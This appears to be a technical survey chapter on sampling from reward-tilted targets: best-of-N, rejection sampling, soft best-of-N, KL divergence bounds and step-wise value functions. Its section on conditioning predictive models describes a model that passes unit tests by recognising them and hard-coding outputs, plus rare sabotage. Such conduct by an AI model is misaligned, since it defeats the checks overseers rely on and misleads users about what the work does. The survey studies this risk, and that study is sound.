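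Two cases are too few to give a rate, and the researchers present them only as illustrations. They had also removed multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Still, they tested the most recent models in the list, and the two cases suggest that high figures based on "any invalid step" greatly overstate how often a strong model is just lucky. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, reports similar evidence. Of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the documents, 49.5% still reached the right answer, some because the model corrected itself later.

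Another way to detect luck is to have the model rewrite the end of a correct solution. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) did this with solutions by two models of about 30 billion parameters, keeping the first 90% of the reasoning. For short solutions to hard problems, the new endings were right as little as 74% of the time. When a new ending was wrong, the first 90% had not settled the answer, but the original solution may still have been sound, because the model can make a mistake when it rewrites the last steps.

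Some lucky answers probably come from memory. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "miracle step" for a jump to a correct result that nothing before it supports. The researchers made a small model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where its written solutions had contained miracle steps, the right answer was among the 64 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. They also gave leading models 32 problems on which the small model had produced flawed solutions. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers and o4-mini's in 12 of 25, but these figures are a poor guide to ordinary problems because of how the researchers chose the 32.

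Removing lucky solutions requires a weight that also depends on the argument, and therefore a good judge of arguments. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without the certified correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, knowing the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions that the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right, there was no evidence that knowing it helped. The models seem to have relied largely on comparing answers, which the checker already does.

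### Reasoning as a latent variable

If only the answer matters, the reasoning is what statisticians call a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that one sums over. Split a trajectory into a chain of reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$. The probability of an answer to question $x$ is then the total over all the chains that could lead to it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)$$

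Many derivations that are each very improbable can together make an answer probable, so the most likely derivation may not lead to the most likely answer.

Self-consistency, or majority voting, estimates this sum by sampling. It draws $N$ trajectories from the reference model, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer. An answer's share of the votes estimates $P(y\mid x)$ under the prior, with no reward involved. In the toy problem, the model is right 20% of the time. If no single wrong answer has a probability above 0.10, the correct answer wins almost every vote when $N$ is large. But if a common slip leads to the same wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer tends to win, and increasing $N$ makes this error more likely.

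Wang and colleagues describe a weighted version that adds up scores instead of counting votes. If the score is $\phi$, an answer's total score divided by the number of samples tends to $Z$ times that answer's probability under the target. Weighted voting therefore estimates the most likely answer under the posterior, using the same samples from which plain voting estimates the most likely answer under the prior.

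Either kind of vote can be wrong, because samples can agree on an incorrect answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models tasks from a graduate economics exam and added a misleading passage to some of them. Accuracy fell from 62% to 49%, but the models' answers stayed consistent across five repeated runs. When an irrelevant passage misleads most of the samples in the same way, the vote consistently returns the wrong answer.

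The latent-variable view also underlies several training methods. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic algorithm that alternates between drawing chains of reasoning from the posterior given the known correct answer and training the model to make those chains more probable. Rejection sampling is a correct way to draw the chains, but it discards many of them. The paper's alternative, which takes less compute, is to put the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model to justify it. On multiple-choice questions with two models of 3 billion parameters, training on these justifications worked better than training on rejection samples. However, the justifications are not samples from the posterior, because a model that has seen the answer may write a different argument from one it would have found unaided.

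Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train a second model to produce such chains. They write the exact posterior as

$$P(z\mid x,\text{correct})=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x,z)}{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}$$

which is the calculation that gave opening A its probability of 0.4 in the toy problem. Their second model sees a correct answer as a hint, and they train it to approximate this distribution. The main model then learns from its chains through a lower bound on the log-probability of answering correctly. The bound falls short by the KL divergence between the second model and the exact posterior, so a better approximation gives a tighter bound. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) gives the practical reason for using the answer at all: on a question that is too hard for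 the model, chains drawn from the prior may seldom lead to it.

All this assumes that the answer depends on the written reasoning. If it doesn't, $P(\text{correct}\mid x,z)$ is the same for every $z$ and cancels from the formula, leaving the prior, so conditioning on success doesn't select better reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning short at each point and checking whether the probability of the model's answer changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The dependence fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it was close to zero by the end, so the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the dependence reliably grew. The latent-variable reading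 is therefore more plausible for problems that the model cannot solve without working through them.

### Choosing a target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues see the main advantage of the Bayesian view as separating modeling (choosing the target) from inference (approximating it). Problems with the two need different fixes. If 20% of a sampler's correct solutions are lucky because 20% of the target's are, the sampler is working correctly, and only a different weight will help. If the target opens with B 60% of the time and the sampler does so 90% of the time, the target may be fine, and the sampler needs a better algorithm or more computation. Mistaking a modeling problem for an inference problem can make the results worse, because a more accurate sampler reproduces the faults of a badly chosen target more closely.

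They also use this view to explain why training with a KL penalty works, while maximizing reward alone leads to collapse. Generative distributional control, which trains a model toward a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to training with the penalty. They conclude that training succeeds because the model approaches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

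In practice the separation is less strict, because milder targets take less compute to sample from. On a problem with a success rate of one in a million, someone may settle for a milder target because sampling from the preferred one would take too much compute.

### What the prior brings with it

The target favors successful trajectories, but the prior determines which kinds of success are common. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what this implies for safety. It treats a language model as a predictor of the world that produced its training text. Conditioning the model on an observation gives a distribution over the circumstances most likely, under the model, to have produced that observation. For example, suppose the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information might infer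 that he moved home to family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, even though whoever supplied the observation chose neither explanation.

They treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning, so the argument also applies to the reward-weighted target. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly with probability 0.02 and, with probability 0.005, writes code that recognizes the unit tests and returns the expected outputs. Conditioning on passing the tests raises the probability of cheating to 20%. On a harder task, where the honest probability falls to 0.0005 and the cheating probability is still 0.005, conditioning raises it to 91%. The reward is the same in both cases, and cheating has a larger share on the harder task only because the honest solution is less likely.

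Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition only on observations. One can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, and a thief could produce the same image by putting a screen in front of the camera. Conditioning on a checker's approval has the same limit, so solutions that pass by luck remain in the posterior.

There is still a good case for the prior as a safeguard. With a right-or-wrong checker, conditioning can multiply the probability of any behavior by at most $1/Z$. If the reference model sabotages its work once in a billion trajectories and succeeds once in a hundred, the posterior contains sabotage at most once in ten million. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty has no such limit. Hubinger and colleagues also argued that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that pursues it. They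 considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models.

This protection weakens as tasks get harder, because $1/Z$ grows as the success rate falls. It also covers only behavior that is rare to begin with, and human text does not guarantee good conduct. Korbak and colleagues observe that language models reproduce the offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty of their training data. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model may predict the output of other AI systems, including malign ones, without anyone noticing. Their main remedy is to condition on signs that a human wrote the text. They are also cautious about step-by-step reasoning, which they consider only as trustworthy as the reasoner the model is predicting.

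Developers have already trained many of today's reference models on instructions and rewards, so these models are not pure predictors of human text. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model can still be described as a predictor after training on human feedback. The factor of $1/Z$ also applies to these models, but it limits departures from whatever behavior the earlier training produced.

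## Best-of-N selection and how it relates to the target

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target. One attempt produces and accepts trajectory $s$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\phi(s)/\phi_{\max}$. Dividing this by the overall acceptance probability, $Z/\phi_{\max}$, gives $\pi^*(s)$. In the toy problem, rejection sampling took an average of 5 attempts when conditioning on success and 3.2 for the exponential target at $\beta=0.5$.

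An unlucky run can take much longer than the average. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) traces rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951 and gives the number of attempts it needs in terms of $M$, the largest factor by which the target multiplies any outcome's probability. Here $M=\phi_{\max}/Z$. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is at most $e^{-n/M}$, so with $M=5$, 24 attempts give at least a 99% chance of an accepted sample.

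A cautiously high guess at $\phi_{\max}$ increases the number of attempts needed. If we know only that the toy reward is at most 2, when it is really at most 1, every acceptance probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$, the average number of attempts rises from 3.2 to 24. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that exact rejection becomes infeasible for the same reason as $\beta$ shrinks. They learn a lower cap from data and accept everything above it. For whole trajectories, a cap of $c$ amounts to replacing $\phi$ with $\min(\phi,c)$, which takes fewer attempts but treats all trajectories above the cap as equally good. They apply the idea to each step of diffusion models, which refine a whole output in stages. With a diffusion language model and a fixed prompt, they matched best-of-N's results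 with 20% to 40% fewer queries.

### The distribution of the best of N

Best-of-N draws $N$ complete trajectories from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It always finishes after $N$ samples and doesn't need $\beta$ or $\phi_{\max}$. But it has no specified target, so we have to work out which distribution it samples from.

Let $F(s)$ be the reward quantile of $s$, the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model has a reward no higher than $r(s)$. Assume for now that rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen. The quantile of a random sample is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples has a quantile below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. The derivative of $u^N$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, so

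$$\pi_N(s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\cdot N\,F(s)^{N-1}$$

With $N=4$, selection multiplies a trajectory's probability by 4 if its score is at the top, by 0.5 if it is at the median, and by 0.06 if it is at the 25th percentile.

Text is discrete, so the same output can appear twice. For this case, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability as $F(s)^N-F^-(s)^N$, where $F^-$ counts only samples with a strictly lower reward. The formula assumes that different outputs have different rewards. It closely matches the continuous formula when every output is very improbable.

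The continuous formula has the form of the exponential target. Since $F^{N-1}=\exp((N-1)\ln F)$, best-of-N samples exactly from the target whose reward is $\ln F$, with

$$\beta=\frac{1}{N-1},\qquad Z=\frac1N$$

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) derives this identity, along with a correction for repeated outputs. Best-of-N is therefore the optimal trade-off between KL divergence and the logarithm of the reward's quantile, rather than the reward itself. Best-of-4 corresponds to $\beta=1/3$ and best-of-101 to $\beta=0.01$.

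The logarithm rises steeply at the bottom of the ranking and slowly at the top. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69 to $\ln F$, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-N does more to avoid bad responses than to seek out exceptional ones. They conjecture that this makes it less vulnerable to flaws in the reward.

### Ranks and sizes

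Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. If all the rewards are positive, we could cube them or take their logarithms and still end up selecting the same sample. The exponential target, however, depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are better than the rest, and all the others are equally good. Best-of-4 returns one of the better responses 3.9% of the time, whether their reward is 1 point or 10 points higher. The exponential target at $\beta=1$ gives them a total probability of 2.7% in the first case and 99.6% in the second.

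For a Bradley-Terry score, a 10-point difference means that raters would almost always prefer the better response, so best-of-N discards real information here by ignoring the size of the difference. The case for ignoring the size is that it may be unreliable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a true numerical reward exists when people only compare pairs of responses. They judge a method by its win rate, which depends only on how responses rank. The win rate is the probability that the method's response beats a fresh sample from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win.

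For continuous rewards, best-of-N has a win rate of exactly $N/(N+1)$. If we draw $N+1$ samples and set one aside as the opponent, each sample is equally likely to be the best, and the other $N$ belong to best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues prove that with repeated outputs the win rate can only be lower.

Whether best-of-N is judged optimal depends on the measure used. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen $N$ and a learned reward that ranks most pairs correctly, best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal for expected reward. The two results agree for right-or-wrong rewards, where win rate and expected reward are essentially the same.

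### How far selection moves the model

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is the average of $\ln(\pi_N/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its own outputs. For continuous rewards that logarithm is $\ln N+(N-1)\ln F$. The quantile of the winner has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the average of $\ln F$ is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln u\,du=-\frac1N$$

and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

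The divergence grows slowly: 0.64 nats for $N=4$, 1.84 for $N=16$ and 3.6 for $N=100$.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as always exact. This can be shown by pairing each sample with an independent random number that breaks ties. The pairs have a continuous ranking, so the formula holds exactly for them. Discarding the random number can't increase the KL divergence and usually reduces it.

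The gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on how often outputs repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $N=100$, that is about 0.02 nats. But if the best output is fairly common, the error grows without limit as $N$ increases. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. They also found that the formula was well above the true value for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answering "What is the capital of France?", even for $N$ around 20.

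A proposed estimate of the KL divergence also uses the reference model's probability $\varepsilon$ for the selected response. It stays near the formula when $N\varepsilon$ is small and levels off at about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ when $N\varepsilon$ is large. Earlier published curves of quality against KL divergence therefore understated the quality of best-of-N at a given divergence, because the formula overstated how far the selected outputs were from the reference model.

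Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-N with a variant of rejection sampling that keeps drawing until a reward passes a threshold. If a share $w$ of samples passes, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/w)$, and wins $1-w/2$ of its comparisons. The results for continuous rewards are:

| Method | Average samples | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
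| Repeat until in the top quarter | 4 | 1.39 | 0.875 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

The threshold gives a higher win rate than best-of-N for the same number of samples, but a lower one for the same divergence. Someone who has a trustworthy reward and can draw only a limited number of samples would prefer the threshold, while someone who wants to preserve the model's other abilities would prefer best-of-N.

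### Selection with a right-or-wrong checker

A checker produces ties on a massive scale, because every correct solution has the same reward. Suppose best-of-N breaks ties at random. It then returns a correct solution whenever at least one of the $N$ samples is correct, so its success rate is the pass@N formula, $1-q^N$, where $p$ is the model's success rate and $q=1-p$. In the toy problem, with $p=0.2$, the divergence is well below the continuous formula even if no text ever repeats:

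| N | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) | ln N − (N−1)/N | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 0.20 |

The divergence levels off at $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, the value for conditioning on success. Further selection cannot raise it because the checker cannot rank one correct solution above another.

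The last column exists because best-of-N is exactly a member of the tilted family here. Random tie-breaking leaves the odds among correct solutions unchanged, and likewise the odds among wrong ones. The only thing that changes is the balance between the two groups. Selection multiplies the probability of each correct solution by $(1-q^N)/p$ and that of each wrong one by $q^N/q$. The ratio of the two factors is the ratio of the weights:

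$$\frac{\phi(\text{correct})}{\phi(\text{wrong})}=\left(q^{-N}-1\right)\frac{q}{p}$$

For $N=4$ in the toy problem, this is 5.77. Setting it equal to $e^{1/\beta}$ gives $\beta=0.57$, so best-of-4 and the exponential target at that $\beta$ are the same distribution.

For a given $N$, the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the odds of a correct solution depends on the model's success rate. With $N = 16$, the factor is about 17 when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 138 at 20%, and 65,535 at 50%. It approaches $N$ as the success rate approaches zero. A fixed $\beta$ would instead multiply the odds by the same factor on every prompt. Best-of-N therefore applies its weakest tilt to the hardest problems. At a 1% success rate, all 16 samples still fail 85% of the time.

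### Stopping early

A fixed $N$ also wastes samples on easy problems. With a reliable checker, sampling can stop at the first correct solution. The first correct sample has the same distribution as a randomly chosen correct one, so the output distribution doesn't change. The average number of samples falls to $(1-q^N)/p$. For best-of-16 in the toy problem, that is 4.9 instead of 16.

Knowing when to stop sampling is harder without a checker. Singh and Chowdhury describe several earlier stopping rules in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). One by Kalayci and colleagues stops when the expected benefit of another sample no longer justifies the compute it requires, and one by Raman and colleagues sets the sampling budget after a short trial run. Singh and Chowdhury object that such rules depend on tuned thresholds and give no control over how often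 they stop on the wrong answer.

Their own rule groups samples by final answer and stops when it has enough evidence that one answer holds a majority under the model. For each answer, the rule keeps a running bet, at even odds, that the next sample will give that answer again. If the answer's true probability is at most one half, the bettor can't expect to gain, so large accumulated winnings are strong evidence of a majority. The rule divides the permitted error rate among all the answers that appear, so the chance of ever certifying a non-majority answer stays below the chosen limit, even though the rule checks after every sample. The reward model only sets the size of the bets, so a bad one delays stopping without invalidating the guarantee.

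The rule adapts the number of samples to the prompt. With a 5% error limit, the leading term of that number is about 8 for an answer that the model gives 90% of the time and about 150 for one that it gives 60% of the time. If the budget runs out first, the rule uses a reward-weighted vote. On a mathematics benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model and at most 512 samples, the rule was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N and used a 61.7% smaller budget.

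The guarantee covers the majority answer, which may be wrong. Singh and Chowdhury acknowledge that when a model is confidently mistaken, the rule quickly certifies its wrong answer. In the toy problem, the correct answer has a probability of 0.20 under the reference model, so the rule is unlikely ever to certify it, whereas conditioning on success would return only the correct answer.

### Soft best-of-N

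Best-of-N has only one setting, $N$, which controls both the number of samples and the strength of the selection. Drawing more samples therefore doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the exponential target at a particular $\beta$. In the toy problem, the target at $\beta=0.5$ succeeds 65% of the time, while best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time and best-of-8 83%. Increasing $N$ beyond 8 moves the success rate further from the target's.

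*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) separates the two roles. It draws $N$ samples as before, but chooses among them at random, giving sample $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{r(s_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{r(s_j)/\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. When $\beta$ is very large, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and the output is a plain sample from the reference model. For any fixed $\beta$, the output distribution converges to $\pi^*$ as $N$ grows, because the denominator divided by $N$ is an estimate of the normalizer $Z$ that improves with more samples.

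For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the remaining error:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{N,\beta})\le\frac1N\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{N,\beta}$ is the distribution of soft best-of-N's output. The toy problem is small enough to compute the true values for comparison, at $\beta=0.5$:

| N | Success rate | True KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
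| 4 | 0.45 | 0.078 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| Target | 0.65 | 0 | |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also states that the $1/N$ rate is the best possible and gives a right-or-wrong reward as the example. The toy problem contradicts this. At $N=1$, where soft best-of-N is just the reference model, the paper's expression for the exact divergence gives 1.26 nats, but the true value is 0.47. From $N=4$ to $N=16$ the divergence falls by a factor of about 18, whereas a $1/N$ rate would give a factor of 4. It falls faster because overestimates and underestimates of $Z$ mostly cancel over many runs. The error left in each probability is of order $1/N$, and the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so it shrinks roughly as $1/N^2$. The paper's upper bound is still valid, but soft best-of-N converges faster than the paper states.

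A small $\beta$ still requires many samples. The same bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats for $\beta$ down to about 0.5 with 16 samples, and only down to about 0.17 with 1,000. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study the same method but focus on rewards that are only estimates, where hard selection at large $N$ can lower true quality and softer selection helps.

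Sriraman and Block instead use ranks to separate the strength of selection from the accuracy of sampling. Their variant draws $N$ samples, keeps the top $1/M$ of them by reward, and returns one of these at random. Its output distribution is within total variation distance $1/N$ of the reference model restricted to its top $1/M$ of responses. $M$ therefore sets the strength of selection, while increasing $N$ only improves accuracy.

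### Long outputs

Ordinary best-of-N samples from an exponential target for the log-quantile. In some settings it also comes close to the exponential target for the original reward. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study a simplified model that draws $m$ tokens independently from a fixed distribution, where the reward sums one score per token. They allow both methods a KL divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, which for best-of-N means $N=e^{m\delta}$ samples. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence of best-of-N from this second target, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

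The reason is that in a long sequence only the proportions of the different tokens affect the reward. The best of $e^{m\delta}$ samples almost always has nearly the proportions that the exponential target produces. The theorem concerns the divergence per token, so the total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local terms. They also show that, for a single draw with no ties, the two distributions are identical only if the rewards have an exponential distribution below some maximum $b$, so that $F=\exp((r-b)/(\beta(N-1)))$ for rewards up to $b$. The log-quantile is then linear in the reward, so the two distributions are equal by Sessa and colleagues' identity.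 The distributions are also identical for right-or-wrong rewards, the only other such case, which the theorem excludes because those rewards have ties.

The two methods may often agree closely, even when they don't agree exactly. Yang and colleagues generated random distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, and the divergence between the methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

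These results explain why best-of-N does well with smooth, additive rewards such as a penalty for repetition. They apply less well to reasoning, where one wrong sign can make a correct solution wrong. They also require many samples. Even a shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which requires on the order of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, samples.

### Why the number of samples grows exponentially

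The exponential cost comes from a simple limit on selection. To return a particular trajectory, a method has to find it among its $N$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$. No rule for choosing among finished samples, however clever, can multiply a trajectory's probability by more than $N$. If the target multiplies it by more, the excess is out of reach. The total excess is

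$$\mathcal{E}_N=\sum_s\max\big(\pi^*(s)-N\pi_{\text{ref}}(s),\,0\big)$$

and the total variation distance between the output and the target is at least this large.

A related quantity measures coverage, meaning how well the reference model covers what the target favors. Sriraman and Block define it as the share of the target's probability on trajectories that the target makes at least $M$ times as likely as the reference model does:

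$$\mathrm{Cov}_M=P_{s\sim\pi^*}\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\ge M\right)$$

Coverage is poor when this share stays large even for large $M$. The excess $\mathcal{E}_M$ is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M$. When the target is conditioned on success, the ratio is $1/p$ for every correct solution, where $p$ is the success rate. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 100 samples cannot reach at least 90% of the target.

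The KL divergence of the target from the reference model is the average of $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over samples from the target. If most of those samples have a log-ratio near the average, the target typically multiplies their probabilities by about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and $N$ has to be about that large, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.72. For conditioning on success, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is exactly $1/p$, the average number of attempts per correct solution.

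Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove a general version. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting samples from another, and soft best-of-N chooses its output with the same kind of weights. They show that, in a fairly general setting, about $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ samples, up to a constant factor in either direction, are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, with a sharp cut-off on a logarithmic scale. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) observes that their theorem leaves the range within that factor open and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles it.

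The rule can fail badly when the log-ratios vary a lot. Suppose a target gives 10% of its probability to solutions that the reference model writes once in a million samples, and otherwise matches the reference model. Its KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, so the rule gives three samples. These are enough for most of the target but will almost never include the rare solutions. Getting within a total variation distance of 0.05 takes at least 50,000 samples. Block and Polyanskiy show that, when only the KL divergence is known, roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon}$ samples guarantee a distance of $\varepsilon$, and that some targets need nearly that many.

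A better reward model doesn't remove the need for many samples. Sriraman and Block construct problems where the learned reward is perfect and the target makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as the model does. On these problems, any method that draws complete responses and picks one still needs on the order of $M$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target's win rate. Their lower bound does not cover methods that score a partial solution and redirect it while the model is still writing.

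## Scoring unfinished reasoning: the value function and step-by-step guidance

Best-of-N finishes every solution it starts, including those that go wrong in the first line. A method that can score unfinished work can change course earlier. The ideal score for this purpose is the value function $V^*$, the average weight that the reference model would reach if it continued from an unfinished trajectory. Leaving the prompt out of the notation,

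$$V^*(s_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi(s_{1:T})\mid s_{1:t}\big]$$

For a right-or-wrong checker, $V^*$ is the chance of success from the current point. Once the trajectory is finished, nothing is left to average, so $V^*=\phi$. Before the first step, the average covers all trajectories, so $V^*(\text{start})=Z$.

We can compute the average in two stages, first over everything that might follow a particular next step and then over the next steps themselves. The first stage gives the value after that step, so

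$$V^*(s_{1:t})=\sum_{s_{t+1}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})\,V^*(s_{1:t+1})$$

The value of a partial solution is the average of the values of its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the model is to take each one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of recursion a Bellman equation. In the toy problem, brute force (A) has a value of 0.1 and the substitution (B) has a value of 0.6, so the value at the start is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, the model's success rate.

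With an exponential weight, $V^*$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ rather than of the reward itself, so it favors openings that might lead to a very high reward. For example, if one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, their average rewards are the same, but at $\beta=0.1$ the second has a value about 74 times as high. If the reward comes from a checker that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $V^*=1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so the same estimate of $p$ works for any $\beta$.

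### Sampling one step at a time

Given $V^*$, we can sample from the target from left to right. At each point, we choose the next step with probability

$$\pi^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})\,\frac{V^*(s_{1:t+1})}{V^*(s_{1:t})}$$

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities sum to 1. When we multiply them over all $T$ steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the last value and the first:

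$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:T})\,\frac{V^*(s_{1:T})}{V^*(\text{start})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:T})\,\phi(s_{1:T})}{Z}=\pi^*(s_{1:T})$$

In the toy problem, the values 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 reproduce the target's 0.4/0.6 split between A and B. After A, the correct ending has probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. The correct ending also has probability 1 after B, so every finished trajectory is correct.

Scoring each step with $V^*$ can greatly reduce the sampling needed. In the earlier example, the solution had 50 steps, the model got each one right with probability 0.8, and rejection sampling needed about 70,000 complete attempts. If a wrong step always ruins the solution, $V^*$ drops to zero as soon as one appears, so the sampler can redraw that step alone. It then needs an average of 1.25 draws per step, or about 63 single-step draws in total.

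How to reweight depends on the size of a step. When a step is a single token, the whole vocabulary can be reweighted at once, and Zhao and colleagues design their scoring network to do this. When it is a sentence, one can draw several candidates from the reference model and pick one with probability proportional to its score, which is soft best-of-N applied to a single step. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that applies rejection sampling to each step instead.

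Always taking the step with the highest $V^*$ does not sample from the posterior. In the toy problem, it always opens with B, so it never produces the correct solutions that start with A. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about greedy decoding in general.

### Learning an approximation

Since nobody can compute $V^*$ exactly for a real problem, researchers train a network $\hat V$ to approximate it, in four main ways.

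The most direct way to learn the value function is regression on rollouts, which are continuations sampled to the end. The reference model finishes the trajectory, the checker or reward model supplies $\phi$, and the network learns to predict $\phi$ from the unfinished text. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average of $\phi$ over continuations, which is $V^*$. One finished solution can provide a training example for each of its prefixes. *FUDGE*, an earlier method for controlled text generation, trains on prefixes in this way with a yes-or-no label.

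Soft Bellman consistency uses the recursion instead. It penalizes the network when its score for a prefix differs from the average of its scores one step later, usually after taking logarithms of both. The true reward enters only at the end of the trajectory, so its influence has to spread backward over many training steps.

A classifier can also recover $V^*$. Rearranging the formula for the target gives

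$$\frac{V^*(s_{1:t})}{Z}=\frac{\pi^*(s_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:t})}$$

so the value of a prefix shows how much more common it is among target samples than among ordinary ones. In the toy problem, B begins 60% of successful solutions and 20% of all solutions, a ratio of 3, which equals 0.6/0.2. A classifier trained to distinguish equal numbers of the two kinds of prefix learns the logarithm of this ratio. The method *SIXO* works this way.

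Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, trains $\hat V$ so that the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat V$ matches the target's distribution over prefixes at each length $t$. It does this by minimizing the KL divergence of the target's distribution from the one defined by $\hat V$. Each update raises $\log\hat V$ on prefixes of target samples and lowers it on prefixes sampled from the current $\hat V$ distribution. This direction of the divergence heavily penalizes a low score for a prefix that could still succeed. Such errors matter because a sampler that abandons a prefix also loses all its continuations. Both this method and the classifier need samples from the target, which must be approximated with weighted samples when rejection sampling is too slow.

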